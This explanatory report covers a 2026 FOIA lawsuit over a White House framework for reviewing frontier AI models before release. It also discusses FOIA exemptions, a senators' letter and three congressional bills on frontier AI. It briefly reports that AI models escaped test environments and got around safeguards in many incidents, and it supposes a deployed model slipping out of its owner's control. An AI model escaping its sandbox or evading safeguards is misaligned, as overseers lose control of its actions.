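Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sent requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's complete text, the companies taking part or considered for it, and its legal basis. It also covers the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July under the June order.

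The group did not ask for the classified tests or threshold. It also did not send requests to the NSA or CISA, although both share responsibility for the framework with the Treasury. Those agencies may hold records that this case will never make public.

ONCD said on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to a declaration the group filed in court (Protect Democracy, 2026). By the end of the month, none of the four agencies had handed over any records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would make the agencies respond faster.

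To get one, the group had to show that an ordinary timetable would be too slow. Its main argument about the framework was that officials apply it again to each new model. Developers release leading models every few weeks or months, so several would be reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine before a normal case ended. The complaint also cites the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks, but outside testers working on the same kind of failure could not tell whether the government's review checks for it.

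Protect Democracy also argued that lawmakers should see how the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse worked before they voted on extending the legal protections it relies on. Those protections, in a 2015 law, shield companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and were due to expire on 30 September. This was a good reason to hurry with the GOLD EAGLE records, but it had little to do with the review of models.

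The complaint says independent and open-source software developers "seemingly have no means to become 'trusted partners'". Excluding them could weaken the country's defences, because banks, hospitals and government agencies all run software that such developers maintain, sometimes without pay. If a maintainer cannot use a new model until the day attackers can, the partner stage does not help that maintainer find flaws first. Some maintainers do get early access, as happened in April with Anthropic's Mythos programme, but nobody outside the process knows how officials choose them.

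Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. Instead, the two sides filed a joint report on 15 September that narrowed the request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny. Protect Democracy still wanted the framework's text and the legal basis for both programmes. It dropped its request for lists of participating companies and asked instead for documents identifying the trusted partners. It would accept whatever officials had given AI companies about GOLD EAGLE's terms.

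The agencies replied on 30 October, a month later than Protect Democracy had proposed, and released nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's account of the joint report mentions a narrower search but no promise to release the results, so the agencies may not have broken the agreement.

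### What the government's index reveals

ONCD's letter covers all four agencies. They found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and judged that they could not release any part of them. An index sent with the letter describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy posted both documents, and Bot Mutiny summarises them.

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
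|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, including one Commerce Department letter | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is only seven pages long, so it can hardly go into much detail on everything the June order told officials to address. This fits the complaints about undefined terms. Technical details may be in other documents that the request did not cover, such as the NSA's.

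The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The next day, OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return. Officials were therefore running a partner stage before they had finished writing the rules for it. The one Commerce letter is probably Lutnick's, because his had a list of approved organisations attached.

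According to the index, these messages identify partners "cleared" (Bot Mutiny's paraphrase) for early access to a covered model, and the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD. This supports OpenAI's account that it sent officials a list and got feedback. The messages continued until at least 17 September, so the practice continued after the June emergency. The index doesn't name the companies that received the messages, so it can't show whether any of them develops open-weight models.

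The agencies pointed to a single record for the legal basis of the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the draft order of 24 May. It dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing, so officials had quickly resumed work on the order. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.

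Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That goes too far if the review is truly voluntary. Officials don't need a special law to test a model that a company freely offers them, but they would need one to stop a company from releasing a model. The argument therefore depends on whether companies can really refuse.

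The index describes no entry as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have written any down, or the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security may have them. Both helped launch the clearinghouse, and Protect Democracy sued neither department.

### The four exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The government claimed this exemption for the framework and the messages about partners.

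Exemption 3 covers information that another law specifically protects. Here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law keeps secret certain information that companies share with the government, mainly signs of an attack and ways to defend against one. A customer list does not obviously fit either category, and a set of rules written by officials seems even further from what Congress had in mind. Companies did send back edits to a draft of the rules, but those edits were not warnings about hackers.

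The claim under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, is the easiest to accept. A list of the banks and software companies that buy from OpenAI would help its competitors, and companies might stop giving officials such lists if they expected them to become public.

The last, Exemption 5, covers internal communications that the government could withhold in an ordinary lawsuit. They include confidential legal advice, communications with the president, and the discussions that lead up to a decision. The draft order fits this exemption well. The framework fits less easily, because courts generally do not let an agency withhold rules it has adopted and is applying as part of the discussion that preceded them. Officials had also shown the framework to people outside the government. The government could answer that the text was still a draft, and companies reported being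 asked for feedback on it in August. If it was a draft, however, the official who called it complete on 3 August was wrong, or at least premature. The government could instead rely on the protection for communications with the president, which can also cover final documents.

### Whether the framework is classified

The government claimed Exemption 1, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording resembles the usual test for top-secret information, which is that its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The claim is hard to reconcile with the August remark, which the official made three days after the date on the document.

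The official may have been mistaken or speaking loosely. The official described "things" as unclassified and did not name the framework, though reporters had been asking only about it. The way officials handled the framework's text also suggests that it was unclassified. Companies had sent back a marked-up draft in July, and officials let company representatives read the finished version at the August briefing. Some of those representatives may have had security clearances, but the government does not normally circulate classified documents for industry comment.

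Officials may also have classified the framework afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classification lets them do this even after someone has requested a document, but a senior official must be personally involved and consider each document separately. If they classified it after 7 August, the court may want to know who made the decision and what had changed since the briefing.

A third explanation is that only part of the text is secret. The framework has to refer to the classified tests, and the government could justify blacking out a sentence that gives a score or describes a test. The act, however, requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. It would be surprising if nothing in a seven-page document, not even the steps for contacting the government, could be released separately.

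Protect Democracy could still lose. Judges usually defer to the government's assessment of harm to national security when it gives a plausible and reasonably detailed explanation, and an anonymous remark to reporters carries much less weight than a formal statement. If the government lost on Exemption 1, it would still have two other grounds for withholding the framework. A judge who doubted all three could read the seven pages in private before deciding. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

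### The senators' letter of October

During the lawsuit, two senators urged the administration to adopt a national response broader than the framework, built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They were Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The senators noted that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped test environments, got around safeguards or otherwise behaved unexpectedly.

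The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, released on 13 October, describes the testing unit CAISI as central to this plan, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Cantwell and Rounds wanted CAISI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks, and qualified private testers to add to the government's work.

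More testers would especially help with open-weight models, because retraining them for a proper check takes a long time. Resuming the regular public reports that officials told the unit to pause in June would also help.

The senators sent their letter to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on superintelligence. Neither is among the three officials Trump put in charge of the framework. The senators may have concluded that other administration officials were now making the decisions about advanced AI.

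### Three bills and open-weight models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they would require before release, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterward. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not mention open-weight models, so how far each bill would cover them has to be inferred from its main provisions.

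Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would probably affect open-weight models most directly. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, with independent organisations checking the models. If "release" includes putting weights online, open-weight developers would also have to wait for approval, and could no longer decline to take part as they can under the framework. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the administration already does, and the Center for American Progress had similarly described the clearance of GPT-5.6 in July as government approval. Officials deny that they approve models, and the reported exemption leaves out open-weight ones, so applying the bill to them would be a real change.

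Approving an open-weight model would also be a bigger decision than approving a closed one, because the approval would be final in practice. A cautious regulator would probably demand more evidence before approving an open-weight model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, could reach open-weight models even earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before "internal or external deployment". Publishing weights ought to count as external deployment, but the requirement to test before internal deployment may matter more. If Tamarack, the imaginary company with 60 employees, planned to publish its model on 1 March but let its own engineers write code with it from November, evaluators would have to test it in November. That would leave four months to warn hospitals and banks instead of one.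 The model would also have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could affect open-weight developers more than the draft's tests would. This rule would clearly cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running its own model. But if a bank downloads Tamarack's model, retrains it and loses control of it, a court would have to decide whether the model was still Tamarack's. A small company that might have to pay for other people's mistakes could decide not to publish its weights.

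Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do the least before release. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent organisations for verification. The government could still block a dangerous open-weight model, but only if it learned of the danger and acted before the developer published the weights.

The version that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July suggests how this could work. Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that large developers would have had to publish their own rules for assessing catastrophic risks and deciding when to deploy a model. The Commerce Secretary could have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Whether the July bill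 covered a developer depended on its computing power, revenue and spending. A company that gives its weights away may earn very little, and a small security firm that retrains someone else's model may need little computing power. If the revised bill keeps similar thresholds, it could miss both, however good their models are at hacking.

Like the framework, all three bills would do little to stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot from posting weights on a server in China.

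None of the bills will take effect soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer; Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it was signed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, the main tests would begin in September 2028, more than two years after GPT-5.6 came out.

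### Whether the extension has happened

One White House official told WIRED in August of a plan to extend the framework to open-weight models, but as of early December 2026 the extension has not been confirmed. The government's October index lists only one version of the framework, dated 31 July, which people briefed on it said leaves out open-weight models.

The index is weak evidence that officials have not changed the framework since 1 August, because Protect Democracy had asked only for the version they completed by that date. The index would not necessarily include a revision from September or October.

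Officials may have had little reason to hurry. The open-weight model that came closest to meeting their condition this autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. If no American open-weight model has reached the GPT-5.6 level, officials could have formally completed the extension and still had no models to review.

Meanwhile, the administration's superintelligence task force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, who do not specify whether that includes developers of open-weight models. Auditors could examine a model before its weights go online, but an audit of a company's general safety practices might not include testing any particular model for hacking ability.

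The lawsuit may not settle the matter either, because if the court orders the government to release the framework, the public will get the text of 31 July, written almost two weeks before WIRED reported the plan.
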